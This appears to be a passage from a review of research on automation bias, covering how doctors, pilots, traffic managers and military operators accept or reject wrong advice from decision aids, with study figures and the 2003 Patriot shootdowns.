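By contrast, an older experiment with the same kind of simulation, *Automated Fault-Management in a Simulated Spaceflight Micro-World* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002), tested an aid that acted by itself unless the person vetoed it within a fixed time, and found that its users checked more than users of a less automated aid. Manzey and colleagues point out that these users could not speed up the repair by agreeing quickly. With a confirm button, a person who skips a check gets to the next task sooner.

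### Whether people have to be busy

If competing tasks cause automation bias, the bias should mostly disappear when a person has only one task. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with technical systems, generally expected this because most of their experiments involved several simultaneous tasks.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, compared those experiments with research in health care. They found automation bias in single tasks too, typically in diagnosis and where advice was hard to verify. A doctor checking a diagnosis may have to combine test results, symptoms and drug histories, which can use up their attention even when the doctor has no other task. On this view, mental load matters more than the number of tasks, and multitasking is one way to create that load.

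This reconciles the two fields, but the evidence is thin. Lyell and Coiera note that studies reported automation bias in very different ways and that few tested whether it was statistically significant against a control group.

A later experiment on prescribing software, reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, also found no evidence that workload increases automation bias. Medical students prescribed medicines in simulated cases of different complexity, some with interruptions. Neither complexity nor interruptions affected the number of errors due to automation bias. The complex cases may not have been demanding enough, or the simple ones may already have been hard for students.

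### Doctors and medical students with wrong advice

In the prescribing experiment, correct alerts greatly reduced errors. But when the software failed to warn of a dangerous prescription, the share of participants who missed the problem was about 25 to 33 percentage points higher than with no software. When it gave a false alarm, between 52% and 66% of participants acted on it, depending on the type of case.

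*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) examined whether participants checked drug references. Fewer did so when the software was wrong than when they had no software, and those who spent a smaller share of their time on the references made more errors. Participants chose how much to check, so the link between checking and errors could partly reflect how careful or knowledgeable they were.

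Practising clinicians also follow wrong advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 clinicians to judge why patients had acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without advice. Advice from an ordinary AI model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. By these figures, the advice would lower average accuracy if the biased model were used for more than about one patient in five.

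*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared 27 radiologists with different amounts of experience. They rated mammograms on a standard scale, and each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
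| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists made fewer errors after a wrong suggestion, but even the very experienced ones were wrong more than half the time. The study had no unaided readings, so it's unclear how many of those errors the radiologists would have made anyway.

In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups. All the doctors had already taken a course on using AI. They were given six written cases and could consult a language model's recommendations if they wished. The group whose recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the group whose recommendations did not contain those errors. Because both groups had advice, the difference combines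 the harm from the wrong advice with the loss of the correct advice it replaced.

The effect of time pressure on whether doctors follow wrong advice is less clear. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to replace a good estimate with a bad one. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

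These experiments all included far more wrong advice than a good system would give, so they measure how people respond to errors rather than how often those errors would harm patients. In *Automation bias*, a review centred on health care, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) report that most research finds better overall performance with decision aids but often overlooks the new errors these aids introduce.

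### Rerouting five flights in four minutes

*Traffic Flow Management Tools* (Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis, 2017), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, varied workload, the quality of the advice and the number of recommendations together. Sixteen volunteers with no experience of traffic management rerouted flights around storms. In each scenario they had four minutes to reroute five flights, with six possible routes for each. Every route had a score based on weather, congestion and delay, and the aim was to choose the highest-scoring route.

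The software recommended no route, one route or three. Participants could see the details of recommended routes immediately but had to request the details of any other route and wait three seconds. Waiting for the details of all the other routes took 75 of a scenario's 240 seconds when the software recommended one route per flight, and 45 seconds when it recommended three. Participants also had to respond to messages and congestion warnings, eight times per scenario when workload was low and 20 times, or once every 12 seconds, when it was high.

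Unreliable software never recommended the best route in the single-recommendation scenarios. It lowered scores only slightly when people had time to look at other routes, but scores were lowest when people used it under high workload. The differences were modest, with all averages between 3,950 and 4,300 points out of a possible 5,000.

In an experiment by Woroch and colleagues, people did better with one recommendation than with three when the software was reliable. The researchers claim in their summary that three were better when it was unreliable, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.264). Three recommendations also gave people more route details without a wait, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a longer list from that of getting more details immediately.

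Half of the participants had learned in advance when the software would be reliable. They did no better than the others when workload was low but clearly better when it was high. They could save their checking for the scenarios where it was likely to matter.

### Measuring workload

The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own effort, frustration and performance. In the original version, they also compare the six items in pairs to determine how much each counts toward the score. Manzey and colleagues instead used a plain average of the six ratings.

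In the rerouting study, the average rating for time pressure rose from 4.59 to 6.52 out of 10 in the busier scenarios, and the average rating for mental demand rose from 5.13 to 6.50. Both ratings rose more with one recommendation than with three, so a longer list does not necessarily make people feel more burdened.

People's ratings of their own behavior can be unreliable. At the end of the study, participants rated their likelihood of using a recommended route at 6.63 when busy and 4.75 when not. But when they rated how much they had relied on the software after each flight, the ratings were almost identical, at 5.16 with high workload and 5.14 with low.

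Researchers can also give people a secondary task and see how well they do it. People should do it better when the main task takes less attention. In the life-support simulation, recording carbon dioxide readings was a secondary task, and people with the most automated aid soon did it more punctually. Their response to the icon did not improve measurably, perhaps because clicking it takes so little attention. A secondary task also adds work, so it can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure.

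Eye-tracking cameras avoid that problem by recording where people look and for how long. Pupils also tend to widen with mental effort, though they respond to light too. A recording could show that a doctor never looked at the second diagnosis, but not that a doctor who looked at it for a long time had considered it. The four students could not report the readings they had opened, so a look should not be treated as a check.

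### How much time each option gets

The time people need to choose grows with the number of options, but how quickly it grows depends on the task. In the 1950s, Hick and Hyman studied simple choices, such as pressing the key that belongs to a particular light. For *n* equally likely options, the Hick–Hyman law is often written as

time = *a* + *b* × log₂(*n* + 1)

where *a* and *b* depend on the person and the task. If *b* is 0.15 seconds, going from three options to seven adds only 0.15 seconds.

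That law fits practised responses, but comparing diagnoses is much slower. A doctor who reads each diagnosis and looks for evidence against it needs time roughly proportional to the number of options. If the doctor compares every pair, the time grows even faster, because three options make three pairs, four make six and ten make 45.

Suppose a clinic expects a doctor to decide 60 cases an hour, each with a shortlist of four options. That leaves 60 seconds per case, or 15 seconds per option if the doctor does nothing else. If reading the case takes 20 seconds and recording the decision takes five, 35 seconds remain, or just under nine per option.

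If a proper check took 30 seconds per option, a case with four checked options would take 145 seconds, and the doctor would finish only 24 cases an hour. To finish all 60, the doctor could check every option in 17 cases and would have to take the other 43 almost straight from the list. Lack of time alone would leave 72% of the decisions unchecked, even if the doctor were neither lazy nor overly trusting.

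If the doctor spread the time evenly, every check would be too short. Spending it on the cases where the program is most likely to be wrong would be better, if the doctor could identify them quickly. A single case that needs five minutes uses the time for five cases, which leaves less time for the others. The face-matching test by White and colleagues allowed 18 seconds for a list of eight faces, or 2.25 seconds per face.

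### Rejecting good advice

People also reject recommendations they should have accepted. Woroch and colleagues report that Wiegmann (2002) found in a laboratory study that some people tried to match their rate of agreement to the software's reliability. If software is right 80% of the time, they agree with it about 80% of the time. If there are two possible answers and they can't tell which recommendations are wrong, they will be right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases, whereas always agreeing would give 80%.

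Seeing an aid make mistakes can also put people off using it, even when it performs better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting errors were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it outperform a human forecaster. An early failure made the engineering students check more carefully, but in another setting it could make people ignore the aid.

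People sometimes reject advice for reasons that have little to do with its quality. In MUFASA, a research project on air traffic control, controllers sometimes turned down advisories that were disguised copies of their own earlier solutions. TU Delft, a Dutch university involved in the project, suggests that controllers may be inconsistent over time, or may resist advice from any source, even a colleague.

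People who often receive poor advice can learn to reject all of it. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often right. But a doctor who gets used to dismissing irrelevant alerts may also dismiss an important one.

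The more accurate an aid is, the more errors come from rejecting its correct recommendations and the fewer from accepting its wrong ones. Suppose one doctor accepts every diagnosis a program recommends, while another corrects every wrong one but also replaces 5% of the right ones with a wrong diagnosis. If the program is right in 80 of 100 cases, the first doctor makes 20 errors and the second makes four. If it is right in 98, the first makes two and the second makes about five. The second doctor may still be better for patients if the program's two errors are missed cancers and the doctor's five are misnamed harmless rashes.

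## Decision aids in the cockpit

Pilots train to cross-check their instruments and usually work in pairs, but experiments since the early 1990s show that they sometimes follow wrong advice, as students and doctors do. How often pilots do so appears to depend partly on when the advice arrives.

### A route between two thunderstorms

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (1994), Layton, Smith and McCoy gave 30 airline pilots a program for rerouting a flight around bad weather. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each worked alone through the same four cases, using one of three versions of the program.

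In the first version, pilots sketched a route on a map by clicking from one navigation point to the next, and the program calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. In the second, they could also set limits, such as no more than light turbulence, and ask for the shortest route within them. The third had the same tools and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began.

The third case tested bad advice. A flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio had just taken off, with thunderstorms scattered along its path. The program treated the weather forecast as certain and automatically suggested an eastern route that passed between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas can grow quickly and might have closed the gap, so a western route was the better choice.

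| Version | Pilots who chose the eastern route |
|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 |
| Suggestions on request | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 |

Smith, McCoy and colleagues describe the same experiment in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* and write that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route, a comparison of four pilots with one. Layton and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups, gives a one-sided p of 0.15, so chance could easily explain it.

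Nine of the ten pilots who saw the automatic suggestion worked out routes in more than one direction, so they did not accept it blindly. Five of the sketchers and three of those who had to ask for suggestions did the same. Several of the pilots who saw the automatic suggestion produced a western route but rejected it solely because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. They then took the eastern route without considering that the forecast for it might be wrong. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route.

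The first case suggests why sketching can make pilots more cautious. The pilots had to avoid a line of storms between Portland and the Chicago area. Of the 20 whose program could suggest routes, 18 took its northern route, which passed close to the storms. Only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose that one, and six flew farther north. To draw each leg, they had to zoom in on where the shorter route passed near the storms, and they began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on a national map. All these routes were acceptable, but the same failure to question the forecast was dangerous on the way to San Antonio.

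Sketching also had drawbacks. In the second case, four of the ten sketchers flew south around a storm and into headwinds, which added about eight minutes and increased fuel use by about 3%. Three sketchers had never opened the wind display. Of the 20 other pilots, 19 went north. On the flight to San Antonio, one sketcher went so far around the storms that he used 24% more fuel than the western route required. The sketcher who chose the bad eastern route had drawn it himself, one leg at a time.

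Layton and colleagues propose that the program show the best route on each side of a storm and let the pilot compare them, which would avoid a shortlist of nearly identical routes. They warn that pilots could still fixate on the routes shown and overlook a better one.

Dispatchers, the airline staff who plan flights from the ground, use similar tools. A companion report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes the same experiment with 27 dispatchers. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* and concluded that an early suggestion affects how people assess the situation and judge the alternatives. A poor suggestion can therefore strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

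### Missed warnings and false instructions

Pilots also have to notice and respond to changes, which takes less thought than planning a route. The psychologist Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames Research Center, studied this in students. Skitka gives the results in *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA.

In one experiment, 80 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid sometimes failed but that the gauges and map were always right.

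The aid gave the right instruction for 88 of the 100 events, missed six and gave a wrong instruction for six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. Students without the aid received no instructions, and their figure in the third row is their total minus their other figures.

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct instruction | 83.0 | 71.9 |
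| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People gave about 11 more correct responses with the aid when it worked, and about six fewer when it failed. If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would lower the total number of correct responses if it failed on more than about one event in five.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it, and followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. On average, they estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overestimating its accuracy doesn't explain these errors.

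Professional pilots have made similar errors. In a simulator study described in *Automation Bias: Decision Making and Performance in High-Tech Cockpits* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the other instruments did not confirm a fire. Some later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared.

Skitka also gave 70 students a written scenario about an engine fire. After a loud bang, the computer reports a fire in engine 1, while the gauges indicate that engine 2 is failing. The students had to choose which engine to shut down, knowing how reliable each source was. Overall, they showed no preference for the computer and usually followed whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concludes that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they don't check the gauges, rather than because they check them and trust the computer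 more.

That conclusion may be too simple, because the written scenario told students about the contradiction, whereas a pilot would have to notice it. In Manzey and colleagues' simulation, most of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to check it.

### What the second person catches

An airliner has two pilots partly so that one can catch the other's mistakes. To test whether a second person also catches the computer's mistakes, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" followed the target and pressed the buttons. The "co-pilot" helped watch for events while doing multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work.

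The differences in performance between pairs and individuals were not statistically significant. Across both groups, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed an average of 3.25 of its six wrong instructions.

If each member of a pair had missed 31% of the unannounced events independently, both would have missed the same event only about 10% of the time, or roughly 0.6 events out of six. Either the co-pilots weren't watching closely, or both people tended to miss the same events because they were waiting for the aid to announce them. People also often make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing.

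Telling participants that they must verify instructions did not significantly reduce either kind of error, and neither did adding the word "verify" to each instruction. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but had no effect on missed events.

Student pairs lack the training and fixed procedures of an airline crew. A parallel simulation at NASA Ames used two-pilot crews, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem for them. But that study did not test pilots working alone, so it can't show how many errors the second pilot prevented.

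A second pilot may still catch other kinds of errors, such as a mistyped airport or a forgotten fuel check, because these don't start with advice that both pilots have seen. The student experiment did not test this. A dispatcher on the ground provides another check, but a weaker one if the dispatcher's screen shows the same suggested route.

### Stating the problem or giving an order

A status display shows pilots what is wrong, such as ice on the tail, while a command display shows them what to do about it, such as which flap setting to use. Onnasch and colleagues found that automation failures are more harmful when the automation goes beyond analysis to selecting an action, as a command display does.

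In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared status and command displays for icing, where ice on the wings and ice on the tail can require nearly opposite responses. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches. Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither.

Status and command displays both helped pilots when the information was correct. When it was wrong, pilots with a display handled the aircraft worse than pilots without one, and the harm was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Command displays may have done more harm because a pilot with a status display still has to work out the response, and may notice while doing so that the information doesn't match how the aircraft is flying.

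People may also be more inclined to follow an instruction because it calls for action. In another of Skitka's written scenarios, a computer and a set of gauges gave conflicting indications of whether a nuclear reactor was overheating. The 61 students tended to follow whichever source indicated that a shutdown was needed.

### Four versions of a diversion aid

The invented diversion software gives the captain a ranked list only after something has gone wrong. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested whether software could help more by supporting pilots earlier. (This is a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who ran the image-labelling experiment.)

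Thirty-two professional pilots took part, two of them captains and the rest first officers, with a median of 2,500 flying hours. Each flew a simulated Airbus A320 alone, with a tablet alongside. The tablet showed a map and a table of nearby airports, including their runways and weather, the flying time to each and the fuel left on arrival. Eight pilots used each version of the software.

| Version | During normal flight | After the emergency |
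|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Not available | Map and table without advice |
| Recommendations | Not available | Ranked table with up to three recommended airports and coloured warnings |
| Continuous support | Table with coloured warnings | Table with warnings adjusted to the emergency |
| Combined | Table with coloured warnings | Same as the recommendations version |

The ranking came from a weighted sum, as in the invented software, except that an airport lost more points for failing to meet a criterion than it gained for exceeding it. Pilots who saw recommendations could edit the criteria. The researchers told all the pilots that the software ignored anything not shown in the table.

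Every pilot faced the same three situations in the same order. In the first, an engine failed soon after the aircraft left Geneva for London. The software favoured Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it. The researchers had made this case easy so that pilots would start to trust the software.

In the second scenario, a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea north of Tenerife. The software favoured Casablanca, the nearest airport. Four other pilots who had helped develop the scenarios had preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife, so the researchers expected disagreement. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who received no advice. Without those eight for comparison, the agreement might have looked like strong evidence that the software had influenced the pilots.

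### Hanover

In the third situation, a power failure closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground transport to Hamburg. But other flights to Hamburg would also divert there, and in the real event that inspired the scenario, Hanover had run out of room. The software didn't account for this traffic. The four pilots who helped with the scenarios had brought it up without prompting, and pilots who asked about it in the experiment learned that Hanover was already filling up.

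Zhang and colleagues counted it as overreliance when a pilot chose Hanover without considering traffic. The last column of the table gives a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts, for the share of similar pilots who would make that choice.

| Version | Chose Hanover | Avoided it because of traffic | Avoided it for other reasons | 95% interval for choosing Hanover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
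| Baseline | 1 of 8 | 5 | 2 | 2% to 47% |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 | 0 | 41% to 93% |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 3 | 1 | 22% to 78% |
| Combined | 3 of 8 | 5 | 0 | 14% to 69% |

With groups of eight, only very large differences are statistically significant. Six pilots with recommendations chose Hanover, compared with one baseline pilot, a significant difference in the one-sided test the researchers used (p = 0.02). If one of those six had chosen another airport, p would have been 0.06. Pilots with recommendations were six times as likely to choose Hanover, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.9 to 39.

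The experiment also can't establish that continuous support is safer than recommendations. Neither continuous support nor the combined version differed significantly from the baseline, and the researchers did not test either against recommendations alone. The largest gap among the three versions with advice is six against three (one-sided p = 0.16).

The pilots' reasons make the main result look less dramatic. Two of the baseline pilots avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer, and didn't mention traffic. In total, three of the eight baseline pilots gave no sign of having considered traffic, compared with six of the eight who saw recommendations. The baseline pilots benefited partly from having no list to draw them towards Hanover.

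Pilots with continuous support saw no recommendation, yet half of them chose Hanover. This may be partly because the software marked slightly damp runways in red at several of the other airports, including Berlin. Baseline pilots saw the same runway reports without the colour and dismissed the dampness as harmless or didn't mention it. Many pilots who saw the colour also thought the runways were safe but found the red hard to ignore. A display that only reports conditions can therefore influence a choice if a designer has set its warning threshold badly.

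The fixed order of the cases matters too. By the time the software recommended Hanover, nearly every pilot had agreed with its first two choices. An early bad recommendation might have made them more careful, as an early wrong diagnosis did for the engineering students in Manzey and colleagues' study.

### Advice before or after the pilot has a view

In the medical emergency, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence for a real difference was fairly weak (p = 0.07). Many of them had already chosen Casablanca during normal flight as their destination if something urgent happened, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who had seen no table before the emergency had to start by checking the software's choice.

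After the engine failure, all three versions with advice led to faster decisions than the baseline, by 85 seconds with recommendations alone, 99 with continuous support and 119 with both. The 85-second gain narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hamburg closed and there was no time pressure, the versions did not differ measurably. Decisions were never clearly faster with recommendations alone than with continuous support, apparently because checking the recommendations took up the time they saved.

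Early preparation helped only when it suited the emergency. Securing the failed engine took several minutes, and by then the aircraft was far from where the pilots had made their plans. Before Hamburg closed, most pilots had prepared for an urgent landing rather than for finding a convenient airport near their destination.

Of the eight pilots who had only recommendations, three set them aside when Hamburg closed and thought through the options themselves. Only two of the eight considered traffic, and both were among those three. These numbers are tiny, but they fit with Layton and colleagues' study, in which the sketchers thought more about the forecast when they had to build a route themselves.

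Both experiments support giving pilots information early and withholding the recommendation until they have a candidate in mind. A late recommendation could still be useful. For example, a pilot who had sketched the southern route into headwinds could compare it with the program's northern route and see the difference in fuel. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants suggested this arrangement, but the experiment did not test it.

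Seventeen of the 32 pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Thirty said the main benefit was having so much information in one place. More than half asked what the figures included, such as whether the flying time covered the approach to the runway. Such questions could also have revealed that the software ignored traffic.

One pilot compared a late recommendation with good practice between crew members. The first officer is likely to agree with a captain who names a favourite airport first, so the captain should ask for the first officer's opinion before giving one. Likewise, if both pilots read "Hanover" at the top of the screen before either has named an airport, the first officer's agreement is a much weaker check than it appears. Zhang and colleagues tested pilots one at a time, so their results can't show how often a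 second pilot would have thought of the traffic.

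## Decision aids in military command

A commander who picks a plan from a screen is in much the same position as the captain choosing an airport, but an enemy may deliberately feed the software false information, and a bad choice can kill soldiers or civilians. In both cases, nobody can find out afterwards how the second choice would have turned out, so the controlled evidence comes mostly from simulations, in which researchers know the right answer.

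### Information, ranked lists and recommendations

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, had people identify aircraft in a simulated air defence task and decide whether to engage them. Some saw the aid's identification of each aircraft, some saw its recommended action, and some saw both. Correct identifications and recommendations helped about equally, but wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong identifications, as they did in the 2001 icing experiment with pilots.

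Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared several decision aids in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen people had to match friendly units to enemy ones. One aid only organised the relevant information. Three others gave advice, ranging from a ranked list of options to a single best choice. The aids were right either 80% or 60% of the time.

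People decided faster with correct help than without an aid. When the more reliable aids were wrong, all three kinds of advice reduced accuracy more than the organised information did. At 60% reliability, wrong organised information was also harmful. Showing people alternatives in a ranked list therefore gave no obvious protection against wrong advice. But with only 18 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between a list and a single recommendation.

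Software can also relieve a busy operator without ranking options. In *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) asked people to supervise an uncrewed aircraft and an uncrewed ground vehicle while answering messages and watching a map for units that moved. Software that recognised targets from the aircraft lowered their workload, and they noticed more of the changes on the map. The benefit was larger when the software switched on only for people who had begun to miss changes.

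Changes on a command map are easy to miss. Parasuraman and colleagues cite an experiment by Durlach (2004) in which people detected 79% of changes in icon position, but only 37% when something else happened on the screen at the same moment, such as a window closing. A commander absorbed in comparing three plans could miss an enemy movement that makes all three out of date.

### A first plan that was wrong three times in eight

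Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested a ranked list of only two options. Participants directed several kinds of uncrewed vehicle, and for each mission a software agent proposed plan A, its first choice, and plan B, its second. Plan A was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Participants received this information before each mission, so they had what they needed to catch the error.

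Each participant used three versions of the screen. The simplest showed only the plans. Another added the agent's reasons, in words and in a diagram of factors such as speed and coverage. The most detailed also marked the agent's uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

The table gives the results as reported by Bhaskara (2017) in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for Australia's defence science agency. The last column combines the results in the experiment's ratio of five missions with a good plan A to three with a bad one.

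| Screen | Accepted plan A when it was right | Rejected plan A when it was wrong | Chose correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plans and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plans, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The reasons helped people accept good plans and reject bad ones. The notes about uncertainty hardly changed how often people accepted good plans, but they raised the rejection rate for bad plans by another 14 percentage points. Neither decision time nor reported workload differed between the screens.

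Someone who always took plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time. People with the plainest screen did only slightly better, while people with the fullest screen did far better. But the gain depends on how often the agent is wrong. If plan A were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, those with the fullest screen would choose correctly 88.6% of the time, compared with 95% for someone who always took plan A. The two strategies are equally accurate when plan A is right 88% of the time. People would presumably accept plan A more often from a better agent, and would then reject fewer good plans but also catch fewer bad ones.

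Most armies would want software that is right more often than five times in eight. The experiment is therefore most relevant when the commander has more current information than the software. It can't show what happens when neither of them receives the decisive report.

More explanation doesn't always help. Bhaskara also reviews an experiment by Wright and colleagues (2016) in which an agent recommended new routes for a convoy. People who saw the reason for a recommendation, such as dense fog, accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw no reason. When the screen also gave the time of the report, the difference from people who saw no reason was no longer significant. Wright and colleagues thought that the extra detail had created ambiguity. A careful commander would want to know how old a report is, but "1 hour" may have meant little to people who didn't know how quickly fog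 clears.

Letting operators decide how much explanation they get does not seem to help either. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it explained more, but that choosing the level themselves was no better than having a fixed one.

### A little knowledge of AI

How much people rely on advice also depends on what they already know about AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft in an image belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They could change their answer after reading advice that supposedly came from a human analyst or an AI system.

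People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most experience. The difficulty of the task and the survey's description of the adviser's competence also mattered.

The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and officers who identify aircraft for a living might behave differently. Horowitz and Kahn also measured experience instead of assigning it, so people who know more about AI may differ from the rest in other ways. If the pattern holds for officers, a short introductory course could do harm by leading sceptics to trust the tool before they know where it fails. An army could find out by randomly assigning officers to courses of different lengths and testing them with advice that is sometimes wrong.

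### Plans in seconds

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of trials called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software and military personnel worked out courses of action for battle management problems. According to the Air Force, the software in the second trial made its recommendations in less than ten seconds, and two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems within an hour.

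That is about 300 solutions per problem. No commander will read 300 plans, so a ranking has to remove nearly all of them, and the ranking method matters far more than the number of plans. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said that September that the software had produced plans much faster than people had, but that not all of its plans were viable.

The Air Force reported more favourable results for the third trial. The best software took up to 90% less time than traditional methods, and 97% of its solutions were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their solutions met the same standard.

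These figures come from the organisation that ran the trials and wants the tools. They compare the best of several programs with people in general. Choosing the best program after the trials exaggerates the software's performance, and a comparison with the best human team would be fairer.

Viability is also a low standard for choosing between plans. Suppose a commander could protect a convoy by reassigning two aircraft from a quiet patrol or two that are guarding an airfield. Both plans are feasible and follow accepted tactics, so both count as viable, although one may be much worse. A viability score can't show whether the software ranked the better plan first, or how either plan would fare once the enemy reacted.

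Also, if the judges shared the tactical assumptions built into the software, they might mark down a human plan for being unusual. The scores would be more convincing if several experts rated each plan separately, without knowing whether a person or a program had written it, and if their ratings agreed.

Producing a good plan faster does not necessarily lead to a better decision. If a commander has 25 minutes, cutting planning time from 19 minutes to two leaves 23 minutes to weigh the plans instead of six. The commander could use the extra 17 minutes to question assumptions and consult other people. But a headquarters under pressure could use them to take on more decisions, each with as little thought as before. The trials measured how fast the plans arrived, and a headquarters would have to measure separately how it used the time saved.

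Commanders may choose a plan without comparing it with others. Kaempf, Wolf and Miller (1993) found that officers who direct a US Navy ship in combat chose a course of action in 94% of cases by recognising a tactic that fitted the situation and their rules of engagement. An officer who works like this may read down a list only until something looks familiar. The order of the list would then strongly affect the officer's choice, and plans near the bottom would have little influence on it.

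### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in 2004, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and its operators fired in self-defence.

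Several earlier decisions had made that outcome likely. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The system queried the Tornado's identification equipment but received no reply, probably because that equipment had failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a limited view of what else was in the air.

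The crew had about a minute to decide. They were fully trained, but their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and gave less attention to the specific threats from Iraq or to spotting false alarms. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

The crew could have held fire, and in that sense a human made the decision. But they had one label on the screen, no transponder signal, no easy way to ask anyone else, and training that gave them little reason to doubt the label. An engineer who had never seen the airspace over Kuwait had in effect set how readily the system would label something a threat, much as another engineer set the weights in the diversion software.

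On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's record in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). It found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust the software. Designers had prepared the system for heavy missile attacks, but in 2003 there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft in the sky. The board called for more operator involvement and control.

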